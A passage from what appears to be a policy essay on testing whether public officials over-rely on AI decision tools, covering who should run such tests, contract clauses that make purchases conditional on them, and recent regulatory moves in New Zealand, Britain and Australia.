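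Public approval suits questions of value, such as whether police should scan faces at all, or how much worse it is to wrongly end a benefit than to overpay it. But it is a poor way to find flaws in an experiment. A councillor who reads that officials caught 80% of planted errors cannot tell whether the errors were realistic unless someone independent has checked. Majorities may also care little about the people a tool affects. A council might approve a harsh fraud detector because few of its voters expect to be accused of fraud.

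It would therefore make sense for an elected body to decide before the test whether the use is acceptable and how much each kind of error matters, and for specialists to judge the result. Under Green's plan, agencies would first consider whether the use is unacceptable, but the public would decide only at the end, when the agency has more invested in the tool.

### Dividing the work

Since each possible assessor lacks something the job requires, it is probably best to divide the work so that nobody controls a part they have reason to distort.

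| Who | What they contribute | What they should not control |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A test copy of the version on sale, and a record of its known errors | The cases, the planted errors or the analysis |
| Agency | Officials working at their normal pace, closed cases and knowledge of the job | Which officials take part, or the pass mark once results are in |
| Independent body | The protocol, the choice of errors, the random assignment and the verdict | Whether the public should accept this use of AI |
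| Elected body | Permission for the use, and the weight of each kind of error | How anyone interprets the data |

In Molly's borough, experienced social workers would suggest errors that a tool could plausibly make, and the independent body would choose from them in secret. It would also draw the participants at random from the staff list, because managers might otherwise send their most careful people. The borough would keep its case files on its own computers, so the vendor could not see them or train its model on the test. Afterwards the independent body would publish the method and results but keep some cases back for retests. In an article for The Conversation, researchers from the 2019 project suggested that public evaluations should include results for particular groups as well as the whole population.

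The borough has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should make the purchase conditional on the test. Suppose the borough agrees to pay £20,000 for the test copy and £400,000 for the tool. If officials fail to meet the pass mark, the vendor can repair the tool once, and officials are then retested on new cases. If they fail again, the borough loses £20,000 and some staff time but doesn't have to buy the tool. Without that clause, it would have to either use a tool it knows to be unsafe or write off the £400,000.

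Vendors may object that they cannot control how tired a borough's staff are. The contract could therefore use the tool's own accuracy, which the same experiment measures, to decide who pays for a retest. The vendor pays if the tool makes more errors than promised. If the tool performs as promised but officials have too many cases to check its output, the borough pays and must still delay the purchase.

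Testing several bids together would also save time. With 29 officials per group, testing three tools separately would require 174 people. The borough would need only 116 if it compared all three tools with the same group of officials working without a tool. It would have to allow for the greater chance that at least one of three bad tools passes by luck.

Several recent proposals would use contracts in a similar way, though mainly to examine the software. Henderson and Scrimgeour want New Zealand's contracts to allow independent validation on agreed, controlled test sets, so that agencies don't have to rely on the vendor's figures. They would also make vendors liable for failures caused by design defects. In Australia, the *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* recommends setting transparency requirements for the purchase of automated systems. An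 agency could extend such clauses to cover tests with its own officials by requiring the vendor to supply a working copy of the system and let the assessor alter the system's outputs.

A small buyer may find it hard to get these terms. Henderson and Scrimgeour note that New Zealand uses this technology but does not produce it, and cannot choose what companies build. A global software company might ignore a demand from one borough or ministry, but would find it harder to ignore the same clause in every contract a government signs.

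### What governments have done since 2019

New Zealand has not created the regulator. It adopted the Algorithm Charter, a set of voluntary commitments that agencies can sign, and in December 2023 published a toolkit for assessing algorithms' impact. A 2021 review of the charter suggested considering an oversight body. Bocacao and colleagues found no public sign that the government had considered one, and the panel of AI experts it later appointed has no oversight powers. They also found that no agency had published a completed impact assessment. The government has promised a central AI register and a method for checking AI systems by 2027.

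Bocacao and two colleagues, including Ali Knott, who also worked on the 2019 report, nevertheless argue that the right laws for government AI already exist. Under the Official Information Act, people can ask for the reasons behind a decision that affects them, and the Ombudsman can investigate decisions that seem unreasonable or discriminatory. They say agencies need a single technical manual to replace overlapping guidance. Clearer guidance would probably help agencies, but a right to reasons helps only after the decision, and an official who deferred to a score can still write a plausible explanation. A manual could partly address this problem if it required officials to be tested when the decisions are serious.

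The legal position may change. New Zealand's Law Commission (2026) announced in April that the justice minister had asked it to review automated decision-making by government, including tools that only assist officials. The commission said the country had no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use such tools lawfully and consistently. Before the November election, the Labour Party promised an Office of AI inside the prime minister's department and "clear expectations" about human oversight in the public service, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Labour pledges online safety regulator, rules for data centres*. The office would develop standards and coordinate policy using existing resources, so it probably would not have a large team to run experiments.

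Other countries are also still reviewing the issue and proposing changes. The Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions* reports that Britain's Law Commission has called a legal framework for such decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law". Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes an authority that is independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. It could block a deployment, enforce audits and oversee purchases. Approval for high-risk systems would expire after a set period, and a new use would need new permission. His assessments before deployment would cover equality, data protection and human rights, so they too would need an added test of officials.

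Tukaki (2026) reports in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI* that Australia unveiled a national AI agency in July 2026 to coordinate policy and regulation, which led to calls for a New Zealand equivalent. In March, the Australian MP Kate Chaney (2026) had proposed a framework in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* that would control individual decisions and provide for review and oversight, but keep requirements for agencies minimal and based on risk. Whether a test of officials counts as minimal would depend on how serious the decision was.

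### Whether anyone has the staff

No government appears to have a standing team that tests officials with AI tools before deployment, though some public bodies have relevant skills. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run experiments with professionals, and Britain coordinates an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, according to Henderson and Scrimgeour. But research projects can choose their subjects and take their time, and expertise in evaluating models does not necessarily include knowing how to test the caseworkers who use them.

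Canada's public register gives some idea of the possible workload. Henderson and Scrimgeour report that it lists more than 400 AI systems from 42 federal institutions, including research projects and pilots. Suppose 40 of them needed a test in one year. If a regulator ran every test itself and each took three specialists four months, it would need 40 full-time specialists. If it only approved the protocol, chose the planted errors and analysed the results, each test might take 30 working days of staff time, or 1,200 for all 40. Five or six people could do that, with a few more to handle retests and appeals.

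The figures for time are guesses, but they support using a small body that controls the parts of the test where independence matters most and leaves the agency to organise the rest. That body would still have to find people who understand both experiments and public services. Henderson and Scrimgeour suggest that New Zealand place key staff in equivalent agencies in allied countries, because much of what they need to know about governing AI can be learned only by doing the work. Staff could learn to test officials for automation bias this way only after those countries had started running such tests themselves.
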